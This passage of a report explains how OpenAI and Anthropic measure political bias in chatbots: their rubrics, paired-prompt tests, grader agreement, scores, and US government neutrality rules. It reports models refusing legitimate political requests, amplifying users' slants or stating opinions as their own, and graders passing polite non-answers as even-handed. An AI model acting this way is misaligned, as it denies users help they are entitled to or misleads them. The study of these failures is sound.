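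Hiding the name is the most practical of these remedies for sorting or scoring text, because it needs no retraining and anyone can check the result by swapping names. It doesn't help when the user wants to know about the person, so companies that run chatbots try to change how the model answers political questions in general.

### How companies train and test chatbots

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

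A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
- covering only one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A perfect score of zero is not realistic, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not achieve it. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

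OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. For instance, if one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political responses could show bias under this estimate.

The following month, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described how the company trains Claude for even-handedness and tests the result. Part of the training uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of desired character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to discuss controversial subjects without offering personal opinions. Claude's system prompt also includes instructions to give balanced information, use neutral terms and, when a user asks, make the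 best case for most viewpoints.

These aims can conflict. One of the traits Anthropic has published for Claude, in use since early 2024, is not producing rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But the company's test includes requests for persuasive essays and counts a refusal as a fault. Anthropic says it revises the traits regularly. Seeming neither liberal nor conservative could also conflict with accuracy when the facts favour one side, although the company lists factual accuracy on every topic as a separate aim.

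### Paired prompts

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but are written from opposing political positions. One pair, for example, is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Other requests are for an argument, an essay, a funny story or the research that supports a position.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the first answer in a pair is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. Separate grades record whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request.

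| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not given | not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not given | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Claude models were given a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were given none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the score. The figures also don't show the direction of any bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave uneven answers to about 80 pairs, and these could all favour one side or be split equally between the two.

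The grader was one of the models in the test, so Anthropic checked it against others. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample of pairs, but most pairs were even-handed, which makes agreement easy. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*),

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a κ of 0.55. With *p_o* at 0.92, that implies a *p_e* of about 0.82, so two graders that ignored the answers and only matched each other's usual rates would still have agreed on 82% of the pairs. The agreement is moderate, then, though human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar test.

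The graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The disagreement is partly about what fairness requires, because a polite non-answer to one side may be neutral in tone but still gives that side less help.

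Later models score about as high or higher. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives results without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, which cuts the number of uneven pairs from about 69 to 23. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. (Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.)

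### Issues rather than leaders

Both tests are mainly about issues. Anthropic lists education policy, police reform and abortion among its topics, and OpenAI took its topics from party platforms and cultural disputes. Parties appear in some of the published examples, but neither company describes a test that changes only a leader's name.

A model can therefore score highly and still have a strong negative association with a leader. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against gun control but label a sentence more negatively when it names Trump. Both tests also concentrate on American politics, and OpenAI's test excludes answers based on web searches. Anthropic's test grades one answer to one short request, so it would miss a slant that emerged over a long conversation.

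Paired prompts could work for leaders if each pair asked for the best case for and against the same person. Suppose graders rate a model's case for leader A at 6 out of 10 and its case against A at 8, a gap of −2. If they rate its cases for and against leader B at 7 and 8, a gap of −1, the model has treated A less favorably than B.

This avoids comparing two whole careers, but the records may still be unequal, with better evidence for A's failures than for A's successes. The tester could give the model the same number of verified facts on each side and ask it to use only those. If the gap between A and B persisted, the quality of the evidence would be a less likely explanation.

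### Demands from governments

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. He objected that the chatbots had placed Trump last, demanded records about how the systems worked, and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers. Microsoft received a letter even though the website that ran the test had reported that the company's chatbot, Copilot, refused to give a ranking.

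The question asks for a contested judgement, although it sounds factual. One person might give most weight to Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, and another to his dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes in 2022. A chatbot could state both facts accurately without producing a ranking. If it does produce one, Trump's place in it would not prove that the chatbot is biased or fair.

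Later that month, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* explains. The order applies only to government purchases, but it could still affect ordinary users because most companies sell much the same model to the government and the public.

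The order's two requirements can conflict, much as accuracy and equal treatment do. A truthful answer about one leader's convictions may look partisan to that leader's supporters. In October 2025, it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives 20 November as the deadline for the government's purchasing guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests in the six weeks before that date, so they had evidence ready if an agency asked for it. Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (2025) notes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had publicly attacked Anthropic, which gave the company a further reason to show that Claude was fair.

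The Office of Management and Budget's guidance, issued on 11 December 2025, told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance sets no required score on any test of political bias, which leaves room for different methods of measurement but also gives officials considerable discretion over what counts as neutral.

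Supporters of such rules can cite failures such as Google's Gemini generating historically inaccurate images of America's founders and of Nazi soldiers in 2024, possibly because the company had overcorrected for racial bias. But Brookings says the White House is pushing companies towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". Before the order, Buyl and colleagues warned that a requirement as vague as neutrality is open to political abuse and could restrict free speech and access to information.

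The risk that neutrality rules will favor one leader is greatest when the official who enforces them is also one of the leaders the models describe. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its chatbot describe the sitting president more favorably, whether or not the earlier description was accurate. Requiring disclosure would reduce this risk more than requiring particular answers, provided companies also had to publish changes made at a government's request. Outsiders could then swap leaders' names in the same prompts before and after each change to see whether it corrected an error or only improved one leader's image.
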